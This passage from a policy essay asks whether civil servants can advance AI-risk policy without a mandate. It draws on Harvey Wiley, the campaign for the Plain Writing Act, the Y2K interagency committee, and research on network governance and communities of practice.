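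Harvey Wiley, who became the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist in the 1880s, is one of Carpenter's main examples. His bureau analysed food and found a great deal of adulteration, but bills to regulate it kept failing in Congress. In 1902 Wiley began feeding borax and other preservatives to young male volunteers, whom reporters named the "Poison Squad". He also spent years speaking to women's clubs and working with state food officials, who lobbied for a federal law. When Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about meatpacking in 1906, Wiley's side had a bill and a coalition ready, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act that June. The Act made Wiley's bureau responsible for examining food and drugs for violations.

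Wiley's freedom did not last. After a dispute over saccharin, President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists to review the bureau's findings, and Wiley resigned in 1912. But the bureau kept its legal duties and later became the Food and Drug Administration.

Wiley took over twenty years to get the law passed, and had a laboratory and a salaried post in the relevant field throughout. An official who studies AI risk in the evenings has neither. Such officials may also have less time to build a reputation, since they have to relearn much of the subject every year or two.

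### The campaign for plain language

A later group of American officials started with much less than Wiley. In 1994 federal employees who wanted agencies to write clearly launched a website, and in 1995 they began to meet regularly, according to the government's timeline, *Plain language*. They called themselves the Plain English Network, then from 2000 the Plain Language Action and Information Network (PLAIN). Members wrote guidelines and trained colleagues alongside their ordinary jobs, without a budget.

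They had help from the top for a while. In June 1998 President Clinton sent agencies a memorandum requiring plain language, and Vice President Gore gave monthly "No Gobbledygook" awards to employees who rewrote bad documents. Annetta Cheek, the anthropologist and federal employee who founded the network, worked as Gore's plain-language expert. The Bush administration that followed had no formal initiative, but many agencies kept their own programmes.

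Cheek writes in *Plain Language*, a set of slides about the campaign, that by the mid-2000s, after the first decade, most agencies had heard of plain language, many had small programmes and a few trained their staff, but "the vast majority of government material was still hard to read". Cheek believed that interest among middle and lower staff might matter more than interest at the top. Even so, the campaigners concluded that they needed a law. They wanted it to back up the employees who were already trying and to make agencies aware that Congress cared, though they did not expect it to convert federal writers overnight.

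Some of the campaigners had founded a separate nonprofit, the Center for Plain Language, in 2003. Most of its founders were federal employees. According to *Getting Democracy to Work for You* (Cheek, 2011), its members started visiting congressional offices in early 2006. They first presented plain language as a way to improve government performance, and nobody was interested. They then approached people who cared about small business. One of the Center's board members had been a senior lawyer at the Small Business Administration and knew many of the staff who worked on small-business issues. An old acquaintance suggested Bruce Braley, a new Democratic congressman from Iowa and former trial lawyer who already disliked legalese.

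The Center also needed bigger allies, and mostly found them through personal contacts. A board member from the Veterans Benefits Administration knew the executive director of Disabled American Veterans. Consumers Union joined after a cold call, while Common Cause was not interested. The most important recruit was AARP, the large association for older Americans.

On each visit the campaigners left a CD that included a draft bill, in several versions tailored to different offices' interests. An early version of the bill would have made every agency write its own guidance, which Cheek thought was a terrible idea. PLAIN already had a guidance document buried on its website. Its members renamed the document "Federal plain language guidelines" and linked to it from the homepage, and the bill's drafters accepted it as a legitimate standard.

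Braley introduced the bill on 17 September 2007, according to the House committee's page, *H.R. 3548 Plain Language in Government Communications Act*. It passed the House easily the following April, then stalled in the Senate because Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, had a hold on it, a Senate custom that lets one member keep a bill off the floor. Cheek writes that the campaigners never worked out exactly why Bennett objected. But according to Government Executive's *Utah senator stalls 'plain language' bill* (2008), his aides said at the time that he was worried about the Federal Election Commission, which has to interpret campaign finance law. He feared that precise legal terms would be lost when put into plain language.

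Braley introduced another bill in 2009. The House passed it, but Bennett again placed a hold on it. Utah Republicans then declined to nominate Bennett for another term, for reasons unrelated to plain language. Braley went to see him and agreed to some small changes, and Bennett lifted the hold. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners had a recognised problem and a finished proposal for more than two years before the politics changed.

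The totals in Cheek's slides for the two earlier House votes are each exactly 100 too low, which looks like a misprint. Cheek's 2011 article has the correct figures, which match the debate in the Congressional Record's *Plain Writing Act of 2010* (2010) and the roll calls in ProPublica's *House Vote 185* and *H.R.946*.

| Date | Vote | Official record | Cheek's slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2008 | House passes the first bill | 376–1 | 276–1 |
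| 17 March 2010 | House passes the second bill | 386–33 | 286–33 |
| 27 September 2010 | Senate passes it with amendments | Unanimous consent | Unanimous |
| 29 September 2010 | House accepts the amendments | 341–82 | Not listed |

Opposition in the House therefore grew from one vote to 82. In the final debate Jason Chaffetz, a Republican from Utah, supported the goal but objected to spending about $5 million a year to tell agencies to do what they should already be doing. He also doubted that a law would work, and pointed out that the Senate had defined plain writing as writing that is "clear".

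### What the campaigners gave up

President Obama signed the Plain Writing Act on 13 October 2010. It requires agencies to write clearly in documents that people need to get a benefit or file taxes, that give information about a benefit or service, or that explain how to comply with a federal requirement. Agencies must also train staff, name a senior official to oversee the work and publish a yearly report.

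The campaigners' biggest loss was that the law did not cover regulations. They gave this up in talks with a House committee whose approval they needed. The Center for Plain Language reported that Braley later introduced a separate bill for regulations, but it never became law.

The Senate's amendments narrowed the first category of documents from those "relevant to" getting a benefit to those "necessary for" it. They also added that plain writing should suit its subject and intended audience, apparently to address Bennett's worry about election law. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2008) had passed told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to evaluate the existing guidance and recommend improvements, but the final law does not require this review.

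The law is also hard to enforce. The U.S. Congress's *Plain Writing Act of 2010* (2010) bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complies and gives citizens no enforceable right. Agencies post their annual reports on their own websites, and no one outside the agency is required to read them. Congress provided no money either, according to the Center for Plain Language's *Brief History of the U.S. Federal Plain Language Movement*.

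But the guidelines that PLAIN's unpaid volunteers had written alongside their regular jobs became the federal standard, which was unusual. The Act named them as guidance that agencies could follow until the White House budget office issued its own. The budget office's memorandum to all agencies, *Final Guidance on Implementing the Plain Writing Act of 2010* (Sunstein, 2011), then told them to follow the same guidelines and made PLAIN the official working group.

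### PLAIN after the Act

PLAIN gained hundreds of members when the Act took effect, but still had no budget. It offered free half-day courses, taught agencies to train their own staff, and produced a template for the annual report. In a 2018 interview with 18F, a digital team at the General Services Administration (GSA), two of its leaders described running the whole operation with four volunteers. They had also been unable to correct even a typo on their old website. The Federal Aviation Administration had hosted the site with the help of a supportive senior employee, but a decade later the agency had no PLAIN members and no one to champion the site.

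GSA then helped rebuild the site, and the arrangement worked well for some years. GSA (2021) counted 1,300 members in the plain language community and more than 1.35 million page views in a year. But in September 2025, GSA redirected plainlanguage.gov to a page of new guides on another government site, without involving PLAIN, and moved the old content to an online archive.

Katina Rae Stapleton, a former co-chair of PLAIN, explained the consequences in the Center for Plain Language's *The Federal Plain Language Guidelines Are Missing*. The guidelines that the budget office had told agencies to follow were no longer on the site, the central list of responsible officials was gone, and PLAIN's free training had paused. The Center put the guidelines back online itself. GSA still hosts a plain language community, and in 2026 it was inviting government staff to sign up on its page, *Join the Plain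 Language Community*.

The legal duty has lasted better than the volunteers' site. The National Archives' *2025 Plain Writing Report* (2026) names a senior official for plain writing and records that 27 staff took an online course. HHS's *2026 Plain Writing Compliance Report* (2026) credits the health department's recent efforts with raising the share of its website at or below an eighth-grade reading level from 3.5 to 16.2 percent. The Act sets no reading level, and such scores are a crude measure of clarity. Still, Chaffetz's doubts about the law were reasonable, since more than four-fifths of the department's website is above an eighth-grade level 15 years after the law took effect.

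PLAIN supports the premise that some officials will push an issue that nobody gave them. It gives less support to the optimistic conclusion, because the people who knew the network best decided that voluntary effort had reached its limit and spent four years getting a mandate. Clinton's memorandum had not been enough either. Clear writing is also a much easier cause than AI safety. Almost nobody defends unclear writing, and the cost was about $5 million a year, whereas compulsory testing of AI models would affect some of the richest companies in the world. Cheek advised that a campaign in Congress needs either a lot of money or time, persistence and contacts, and opponents of the officials working on AI could have all of these.

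### Lobbying law and outside partners

Federal officials cannot campaign for a bill as a company can. The Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919 bars them from using appropriated money to influence legislation unless Congress expressly authorises it. Their salaries come from appropriated money, so the ban covers working hours as well as printing and postage. An exception lets officials send Congress requests for legislation through proper official channels, which in practice means through their superiors. The Justice Department has read the ban narrowly, as aimed mainly at large publicly funded campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress, but few junior officials would want to rely on that reading.

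Federal employees keep their rights as citizens, and the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 protects their right to petition Congress, individually or together. An official can therefore write to a senator at the weekend, from a private address, without claiming to speak for the agency. The Hatch Act restricts federal employees' partisan political activity, but not their opinions about a bill.

Secrecy rules may matter more for AI than lobbying rules. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose, without legal authority, confidential business information they learned at work. The most persuasive evidence about a dangerous model may be a test result that the developer shared in confidence. An official could then tell Congress that testing needs more money, but could not cite the test result as the reason.

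An outside partner solves some of these problems. The Center for Plain Language could lobby because it was a private organisation and did not spend federal money. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, but charities can choose a test that counts only spending, so volunteers' unpaid time does not use up the allowance. The Center had no paid lobbyists. According to its *History*, however, the founders' stated purpose was to create an organisation that could include academics, consultants and businesses, not to lobby.

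Since 2012 the Center has also published a report card that grades agencies on how well they follow the Act, which would be awkward for PLAIN's members to do to their own employers. It could also host the guidelines when the government took them down. Federal officials who promoted enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an agency's risks together, likewise set up an association outside government.

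Officials who worry about AI could easily find partners, since many nonprofits work on it, but they would have to choose carefully. An AI company might welcome a rule that burdens its smaller rivals, and an advocacy group might want officials mainly as a source of inside information. Carpenter's bureau chiefs protected themselves by having many allies with different interests. A campaign that AARP, veterans and surgeons all support is hard to dismiss as a front for any one of them.

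### Whether officials should push at all

The objection to the volunteers whose guidelines Congress named in a law is that nobody elected them. Two political scientists set out the main terms of this debate around 1940. Herman Finer argued that elected representatives should instruct officials in as much detail as is feasible and that officials should obey, because officials who follow their own judgement will sooner or later mistake their preferences for the public good. Carl Friedrich replied that modern government had become too technical for this, since politicians cannot give detailed instructions about things they do not understand. He argued that a responsible official must also answer to the standards of fellow experts and to public opinion.

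Advanced AI strengthens both arguments. Few subjects are harder for a politician to give instructions about, which supports Friedrich's argument. But for the same reason, a politician cannot easily tell whether an alarmed official is right. If Gailmard and Patty's model is correct, the officials who have taken the trouble to learn about AI also have the strongest views. A minister who relies on them gets advice from a self-selected group, and may have nobody else in the department who can check it.

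Entrepreneurs also may not push hardest where the need is greatest. *Entrepreneurship in the Policy Process* (2019), by the same team that reviewed the 229 articles, found that entrepreneurs' strategies varied with two of Kingdon's three streams, politics and the available policies, but did not correlate with the dominance of the third, the problem stream. The paper concluded that policy entrepreneurship is not necessarily good. Because officials' time is limited, an official who is good at getting meetings on AI may take attention from a less persuasive colleague with a more urgent problem.

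Leaders cannot ask for advice about a danger that nobody has described to them. An official who understands the danger and keeps quiet also influences the decision, in a way nobody can see or contest. A warning gives elected leaders more options. Whistleblower law already reflects part of this argument, since it protects employees who disclose certain dangers even when their superiors would prefer silence.

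The objection is much weaker when elected leaders can still say no. During the plain-language campaign, one senator stopped the bill in two successive Congresses, a House committee removed regulations, and members argued in public about the cost. The campaigners accepted each defeat and came back with something else. O'Leary's Nevada employees gave their superiors no chance to refuse. This is a better reason to distrust guerrilla government than the quality of its causes, which may be excellent. The founders of Britain's AI taskforce avoided the problem because they had the prime minister's backing.

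By this standard, an official may warn about AI whenever there is something new to say, and should state how uncertain the evidence is. An official who tells a minister that disaster is near, when experts disagree, takes the decision away from the minister, much as hiding a report would. If leaders have heard the case and chosen to do nothing, the official has done their duty, and continuing to campaign in working hours is what Finer feared. But a more capable model, which may appear several times a year, can make the earlier advice wrong, and the official then has a duty to warn again.

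Acting openly is also risky for officials, and the recent loss of job protection for senior US officials has made it riskier. Some of those who care most about AI risk may now prefer to leak a memo instead of signing it, which would push them towards the guerrilla methods that elected leaders find hardest to control.

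## Informal networks between agencies

An official who wants the government to test AI models for a particular danger usually needs help from people in other agencies, because no department covers the whole subject. In the United States, the Commerce Department tests models, the Energy Department has experts on nuclear weapons, and the health department has experts on pathogens. The third premise of the optimistic argument is that officials who study AI risk will find these counterparts and form an informal network without a charter or budget. The doctors and officials who emailed one another about the coronavirus in early 2020 formed such a network, and federal employees interested in foresight have one that has lasted longer.

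In 1978 the political scientist Hugh Heclo used the term "issue network" for the loose group of people who follow a policy, including officials, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and consultants. People come and go, nobody is in charge, and members need not agree or do anything for one another. AI policy already has a large issue network. An informal network of officials would be a much smaller group within it, whose members all work for the government and can ask one another for help.

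Peter Haas popularised the other term, "epistemic community", in 1992. It means a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas's best-known example is the ecologists who helped persuade Mediterranean governments to cooperate on pollution. Such experts can be influential because an uncertain government gets much the same answer from all of them. AI specialists still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and about what would count as evidence for it, so a minister who consults them will hear several answers. Officials who disagree on these questions can still warn each other that a particular safety test is easy to game.

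### Coordination without a common superior

In *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (1992), the political scientist Donald Chisholm studied public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 35 organisations ran buses, trains, ferries and other services. All but four were government agencies, and no single authority ran them. Critics called the system chaotic and wanted mergers. Chisholm argues that much of the coordination happened through arrangements that did not appear on any organisation chart. Staff knew whom to call at another agency, struck informal bargains and expected people to return favours.

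Chisholm divides coordination into four tasks: gathering information, making a plan, telling people about it and getting them to accept it. Official channels often fail at gathering information because people dislike reporting their own delays. Chisholm cites the economist Ely Devons, who described how planners at Britain's wartime Ministry of Aircraft Production got production figures. The planners befriended officials who cared about coordination and sought out colleagues with a grievance who would say what was really happening. American officers developing the Polaris missile likewise called old Navy friends when they doubted the official reports.

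The Polaris officers used existing friendships, while the British planners formed new ones for the purpose. Chisholm expects the British kind to prove more dependable. If Chisholm is right, officials who study AI should get to know people in other agencies before they need a favour. If a developer sends the health department a reassuring summary of a safety test, an official there may learn more from a friend who watched the test, provided the friend can legally discuss it.

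Informal coordination does not work everywhere. Chisholm's account suggests three conditions:

- **The agencies affect one another.** Otherwise they have little reason to coordinate. Chisholm warns against assuming that they do, because most parts of most systems are only weakly connected.
- **Formal arrangements are missing or unsuitable.** Central direction works well for a known and stable task, but badly when conditions vary and surprises are common.
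- **The agencies share enough interests.** Informal contact can help to build a common purpose. If two agencies have conflicting legal missions, however, better coordination will not reconcile them.

Advanced AI fits the condition about formal arrangements well because it changes too quickly for fixed procedures. It fits the condition about agencies affecting one another less well. Bay Area transport agencies dealt with the same passengers every day, whereas the Treasury can do its ordinary work even if nobody in the health department understands AI. The two might depend on each other heavily in a crisis, but agencies have the least reason to build informal channels before one, when building them would be easiest.

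### Three ways to run a network

Chisholm explains why agencies coordinate informally, but a group also has to decide who calls the meetings and who speaks for it. The standard theory comes from *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), by the management scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis. The paper defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own. An informal network of officials fits this definition only loosely, because its members are individuals and their agencies belong to the same government. The theory is still useful for thinking about how such a group would work.

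Under shared governance, the members run the network together and nobody represents the whole. In a lead-organisation network, one member coordinates the others and often pays the costs. The third option is a separate body, possibly a single person, whose only job is to run the network. Provan and Kenis argue that the best choice depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Shared governance suits | A lead member suits | A separate body suits |
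|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust one another | Members trust the leader more than each other | Trust is moderately widespread |
| Number of members | Few, probably under six to eight | A moderate number | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on the network's goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for skills at network level | Low | Moderate | High |

Trust here means how widely members trust one another, not how strong individual friendships are. A network of eight members has 28 pairs. If the members form two groups of four, with complete trust within each group and none between them, only 12 pairs, or 43 percent, trust each other. Everyone trusts three others, but the members would struggle to govern the network together.

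Having a lead member suits networks whose members agree less, because the lead can make decisions the others only half support. A separate body needs more trust and agreement, because the members have to supervise it together. The skills needed to run a network include raising money, settling disputes and dealing with outsiders, which perhaps no member has learned in their ordinary job.

Each way of governing a network has drawbacks. When everyone takes part in every decision, meetings take time, members burn out and a few people end up doing most of the work. A lead member is quicker, but its own priorities can take over and the others may lose interest. A separate body can seem bureaucratic. Provan and Kenis expect successful networks to move from shared governance to a lead member or a separate body, and rarely to move back.

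Researchers cite this theory far more often than they test it. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a 2023 review by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, covered 184 empirical studies that cite the original paper. Only six considered all four conditions, and the reviewers called the evidence small and mostly anecdotal. Among the 47 studies that looked explicitly at effectiveness, networks with a lead member or a separate body did better more often. But shared governance had been studied less. Of the studies that covered just one of the three options, 12 concerned shared governance, 35 a lead member and 50 a separate body. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than for making predictions.

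### The arithmetic of growth

The condition about numbers has the firmest basis, because part of it is arithmetic. In a network of *n* members, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

A network of three members has 3 pairs, one of eight has 28 and one of thirty has 435. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If one member instead acts as a hub and the others deal only with it, *n* members need only *n* − 1 links, or 29 for thirty members.

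If each pair of members has to talk for half an hour a month to stay in touch, each member of a group of eight makes seven calls and spends three and a half hours on them, which an official could fit around an ordinary job. In a group of thirty, each member makes 29 calls and spends fourteen and a half hours, or nearly two working days. If one member acts as a hub and talks to everyone else, that member still spends fourteen and a half hours, but the other 29 spend half an hour each.

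A network that connects its members through one person, a hub, needs that person's employer to tolerate or pay for two days a month of coordination. It is also fragile, because every connection is lost if the hub leaves. By comparison, if one person leaves a group of thirty in which everyone knows everyone, 406 of the 435 connections survive.

Groups can meet instead of calling one another, but meetings have a similar limit. An hour gives six people ten minutes each to speak, but thirty people only two. A meeting of thirty still works for announcements, but it doesn't leave enough time to discuss whether a developer's safety test was any good.

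### The conditions applied to AI risk

An American network on advanced AI would soon exceed the limit for shared governance. One official each from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury would make eight members, not counting the intelligence agencies. Trust would probably be patchy, because officials with security clearances cannot speak freely to those without them, and the most useful test results are often a company's confidential information.

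Officials in an informal network could easily agree that they want to understand the risks of AI. They would find it harder to agree on what the government should do, since some of their departments are trying to adopt AI quickly and others would have to regulate it. The skills and resources they would need to pool depend on what the network is for. A reading group needs somebody to choose the papers, but a group that wanted to test models itself would need computing power, legal advice, access to the developers and people able to run the tests.

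So shared governance could work for a small group that only wanted to learn. A larger group that wanted to influence decisions would probably need a lead member or a separate body to run it. The Commerce Department's testing centre is the obvious candidate to lead, but it has no permanent head. A separate body would need staff and money, which officials cannot commit without approval from above. The theory suggests that a network on AI risk will need senior support around the time it tries to do more than learn.

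### The Year 2000 Interagency Committee

The closest precedent for such a network formed around the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, a technical risk that some government specialists noticed early. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed that the first two were 19, so they would calculate the time from 1995 to 2005 as minus 90 years instead of 10.

The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, ran into the Year 2000 bug in 1989, Kathleen Adams, one of its senior computing officials, recalled in Government Executive's *Social Security's Success Story*. Someone tried to schedule repayments of an overpaid benefit past 2000, and the system could not process them. Staff realised that other systems would also fail, and concluded that they would have to check every piece of software. Adams did not remember having to persuade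 anyone at the agency, which made 50 million payments a month and could not do so by hand.

The job was large but well defined. Mesterharm (1996) told Congress in *Statement by Dean Mesterharm* that the agency had over 30 million lines of software and no automatic way to review them. The agency initially estimated that making and testing the changes would take about 300 years of staff time.

This knowledge seems to have spread little within the government for six years. Adams recalled that nobody else was talking about the problem in 1989. Agencies exchanged data, so one that changed its date format could disrupt another that had not. Social Security had the expertise and a reason to warn others, but no network formed until somebody asked for one.

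In autumn 1995 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, asked Social Security to be the government's champion on the Year 2000 problem and to raise awareness of it (Adams 1997, *Statement by Kathleen Adams*). Adams set up and chaired an informal Year 2000 Interagency Committee. The committee had sponsorship, which falls between no support and a legal duty. Social Security had accepted a request, and no other agency had to do anything.

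The committee probably first met in November 1995. Adams and Mesterharm both told Congress that meetings began then, and an official timeline published in 2000 gives the same month. *SSA's Adams focuses on Year 2000*, a 1996 Nextgov profile, gives July 1995, which would put the first meeting before the budget office's autumn request and make the committee look more like a grassroots effort. But even the profile says Adams agreed to chair the committee, which suggests that someone had asked him.

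Adams had expected to find a couple of helpers, organise a workshop and visit other agencies. At first only three agency representatives took part, by Nextgov's count. There were more than 20 by mid-May 1996 and more than 30 by June. Adams admitted there was some resistance, and thought one reason was how boring the subject sounded. At a hearing, Congressman Steve Horn asked her why some agencies had not joined. The committee was informal, so they did not have to.

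Adams attributed the rapid growth in participation to the congressional hearings in spring 1996 and to press coverage. Social Security's experts testified at those hearings, which gave Congress an example of an agency that had started early. Almost 500 people from government and industry attended a conference that the committee helped to organise in May 1996.

The committee had thirty members, too many to rely on everyone knowing everyone. Social Security acted as the lead member, and by 1997 the group had divided its work among eight subgroups, including ones for data exchange, contract language, telecommunications and medical equipment. The members of a subgroup of six have only 15 relationships to maintain.

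The informal phase ended in November 1996, when a new council of agencies' chief information officers, the senior officials responsible for their computing, made the committee an official subcommittee. Adams said that the committee's purpose did not change, but that she could now report to the council every month, ask it for decisions and get more attention inside agencies.

### What the committee made

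By July 1997 the committee had made several things that no agency would have wanted to make alone:

- **A data standard.** It recommended that agencies use four-digit years when they exchange data, and worked on this with the government's standards institute.
- **Contract language.** It wrote standard clauses for buying products that would work after 1999, and helped to define what "Year 2000 compliant" meant.
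- **A best-practice guide.** The guide divided the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation.
- **A software database.** It recorded whether commercial products would handle the new dates. By mid-1997 it covered almost 3,000 products from over 600 vendors.

Adams later said in Government Executive's *Y2K's Wonder Woman* that agencies had learned they did not each have to invent everything. This is the strongest case for the committee, because if thirty agencies had each built a database of the same 3,000 products, most of the work would have been duplicated.

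The committee's specialists could work out the content of the two products closest to being rules, but they needed bodies with more authority to adopt them. The chief information officers' council approved the data standard and also paid to maintain the software database. The definition of compliance took effect in January 1997 through the federal purchasing regulations, which the committee had no power to change.

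The committee also had no power over agencies' own systems, so an agency could attend every meeting and take home the guide without fixing anything. Adams told Congress that each agency's head and chief information officer were responsible for its systems, and that the committee did not track agencies' progress or judge their plans. The budget office was responsible for that oversight.

### The move to compulsion

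The budget office required the 24 major departments and agencies to report quarterly from May 1997. Its first summary for Congress showed that 21 percent of their critical systems were ready for the year 2000. These figures come from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the General Accounting Office's review of lessons learned. The office audits for Congress. A few months later, the budget office sorted the agencies into three tiers. Four had shown too little evidence of progress, twelve showed some progress but still caused concern, and eight appeared to be doing enough.

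The government had not yet understood how big the problem was. In February 1997 the budget office estimated the cost at $2.3 billion over five years. According to *Statement of Jacob J. Lew* (1999), officials initially thought the work would mainly involve mainframes and old applications, but later found that it extended to personal computers, telecommunications and embedded chips. By March 1998 the estimate had doubled, and by June 1999 it had reached about $8 billion. The committee had subgroups on some of these areas, but its knowledge evidently had not led to a realistic budget.

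Membership of the committee did not guarantee action either. In July 1997 Adams described the committee as representing all departments and agencies. Six months later, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, had no central management for its Year 2000 work, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule for fixing them. The FAA caught up after it set up a strong programme office responsible for the work.

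In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and told agency heads to give the problem the highest priority. Its chair, John Koskinen, had been a senior official at the budget office. Koskinen (2020) recalls visiting each cabinet secretary and agency head to ask for a representative who could make decisions without checking with headquarters, because there was no time to do so. He also persuaded independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve to join. The council's members could commit their agencies, which distinguished it from Adams's committee of people who understood the problem.

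The budget office increased the pressure by moving its deadline for putting fixes into use forward by eight months and making lagging agencies report monthly. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds in October 1998. By June 1999, 93 percent of critical systems were ready, and by December 99.9 percent were. Failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor, though a Defense Department satellite intelligence system stopped working normally until 3 January.

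This sequence fits the shift that Provan and Kenis describe, from a network led by one member to one run by a separate body. But here the President ordered the change, rather than the network's members choosing it.

### What the informal phase contributed

GAO credits the result to congressional oversight, central leadership, partnerships, communication, and extra staff and money. The original interagency group appears only in a footnote and the timeline. Adams took part in the meeting GAO held to collect lessons, so the auditors knew about the committee's work, but they put much more weight on what happened after 1996.

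This ranking may be somewhat biased. GAO works for Congress, and it named congressional oversight among the main reasons for success. It also used the report to argue for a government-wide chief information officer, so it had a reason to emphasise leadership from the centre. Most people at its meeting were senior officials, legislators or their staff. Even so, the dates support GAO's view. About 18 months after the committee first met, only a fifth of critical systems were ready, including systems that had never needed fixing.

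The 21 percent figure shows that awareness and good advice had not been enough. Defense Department staff had been able to consult the committee's guide for some time, but the department described an August 1998 order from its secretary as the turning point. The figure does not show that the committee failed, because large organisations need time to find and repair their software after they become aware of the problem.

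The committee probably helped most by making the later orders easier to carry out. It helped the budget office design the quarterly report that agencies had to submit, and its definition of compliance was in the purchasing rules four months before the first report was due. Without a common definition, agencies could have counted ready systems differently, and the totals would have meant little. GAO's 1997 assessment guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, used the same five phases as the committee's guide, so agencies got consistent advice from their colleagues and their auditors.

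It is harder to say whether the informal phase saved time overall. If nobody would otherwise have acted until 1997, the committee gave the government a head start of more than a year. But if the president would otherwise have created a council in 1995, the informal phase may have delayed the work by more than two years, and the delay may have been easier to accept because the committee seemed to be handling the problem. No source establishes which would have happened, but the first seems more likely because the subject got so little attention before 1996.

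Y2K was also an unusually favourable case for a network. The deadline was fixed, the basic fix was obvious, and every agency could find the fault in its own software. When GAO proposed applying the lessons elsewhere, the budget office objected that Y2K was much simpler than computer security, where the threat changes rapidly. The threat from advanced AI also changes rapidly. Specialists disagree about how serious it is, so a network on AI risk would have to spend time on a question that Adams's committee could treat as settled.

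## Communities of practice and what their members learn

The members of the Year 2000 committee understood computers before they joined. Most officials interested in advanced AI know little about testing a model, so a network of them would have to teach its members as well as connect them. Large organisations usually get employees to teach one another by setting up a community of practice, and the American and British governments each have one for AI. Neither community has published much showing whether its members gain expertise or only awareness.

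### Apprentices and newcomers

The anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger coined the term "community of practice" in *Situated Learning* (1991), a book about apprenticeship. They compared five groups, including tailors in Liberia, midwives in Yucatán and American supermarket butchers. Apprentices learned mostly from slightly more advanced apprentices, by doing small but useful parts of the job. A tailor's apprentice began with the buttons and hems of nearly finished clothes, and so knew what a good garment looked like before cutting any cloth. Some supermarkets kept their apprentice butchers at the wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the meat being cut, so they learned mainly to wrap it.

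Wenger later described three elements that a community of practice must have. The domain is a subject that members care about and know something about. The community is the relationships between members, who must be close enough to help each other and care what the others think of them. The practice is their shared methods, tools and stories. Nurses who meet for lunch in a hospital cafeteria can have all three without realising it, while people who like the same films have only an interest in common. Koliba and Gajda (2009) proposed in *Communities of practice as an analytical construct* that public administration researchers use the concept to describe and evaluate how organisations work.

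For officials who study AI risk, the domain might be the dangerous abilities of new models. The community might be a dozen people who would answer one another's calls. Their practice could include a checklist for reading developers' safety reports, a file of past reports that turned out to be wrong, and wording for requests that gets companies to hand over missing data. A newcomer could start by summarising a published report for the group, then hear what the others thought it had missed.

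Members of a community of practice learn from one another. Subscribers to a mailing list may never know the others exist, and students on a training course learn from the lecturer and then go back to their desks. A working group is harder to distinguish from a community of practice. Wenger-Trayner's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a task holds a team together, and the team disperses when the task is finished. The Year 2000 committee was closer to a team in this sense, since it had a definite problem and a deadline. A community of practice keeps going because its members are still learning something from it.

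### Evidence from agencies and companies

*Communities of Practice: A New Tool for Government Managers* (Snyder and Briggs, 2003) is the most detailed account of such communities in the US government. It covers four, three of which came out of Vice President Gore's office and dealt with children's health, gun violence and job skills. The fourth, at the Federal Highway Administration, promoted rumble strips, the grooves in a road that alert drivers who drift out of their lane. The three from Gore's office each had about ten local coalitions and about thirty core participants, who met mainly by conference call every two or three weeks. A typical call had about twenty people.

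In an example from Snyder and Briggs, the police chief of High Point, North Carolina, told the gun-violence group how his city had halved its firearm homicides. Members from Indiana and Michigan questioned him afterwards, visited High Point, and began adapting its methods at home. This is good evidence that members learned something specific enough to copy, but when the researchers collected their data, it was too early to know whether gun violence had fallen in either place.

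Some argue that nobody can order people to take part in a community of practice. An agency can make an official attend, but it cannot make them share their best ideas or admit that they are stuck, and it would not know if they held back. That is a point in favour of efforts without a mandate. An official who doesn't understand a safety test may find it easier to say so to a volunteer group than in a meeting their boss sent them to.

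Volunteers were not enough to sustain the three networks from Vice President Gore's office, which all ended after they lost their dedicated coordinators. These networks had Gore's backing from the start, so they were not grassroots groups. The study's closest example of a grassroots group is a website for US Army company commanders, who each lead 120 to 250 soldiers. A few experienced commanders built it up to more than 1,500 members, who shared tools and advice, including with colleagues in combat.

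Snyder was a consultant who had written a book on communities of practice with Wenger, and most of the study's evidence comes from interviews with enthusiastic members. This is a common weakness in the field. Chindgren-Wagner (2010) notes in *Climate of innovation in government communities of practice* that US agencies often justify knowledge-sharing programmes by asserting that such groups benefit their members and the organisation.

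Probst and Borzillo (2008), in *Why communities of practice succeed and why they fail*, looked at failures as well. They studied 57 communities in large European and American companies and drew up ten "commandments" for success. Several concern direction from above: a community should have strategic objectives, a sponsor, and results that the sponsor can measure. Others concern learning, such as bringing in outside experts regularly, giving members access to other networks, and keeping rank from inhibiting discussion. They also found five main reasons for failure:

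- The community had no core group of active members.
- Members had too little one-to-one contact.
- Members trusted their own methods too much to adopt anyone else's.
- Members did not identify with the community, often because it seemed remote from their daily work.
- The practice was too intangible for members to show one another how it worked.

Officials studying AI risk would find two problems hard to avoid. Most of them have jobs that do not involve the subject, and they have no equivalent of a working programme that a police chief can take visitors to see, because a prevented catastrophe cannot be observed. The best substitute may be to go through a real safety report in detail together, because members can at least point to the paragraph they disagree about.

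A group without a sponsor cannot follow the advice about sponsors, and companies seem less willing than they once were to leave such groups alone. According to Borzillo (2022), people first understood communities of practice as self-organised and resistant to supervision, but many firms, including BP and Hewlett-Packard, now try to steer them.

### The US government's AI community

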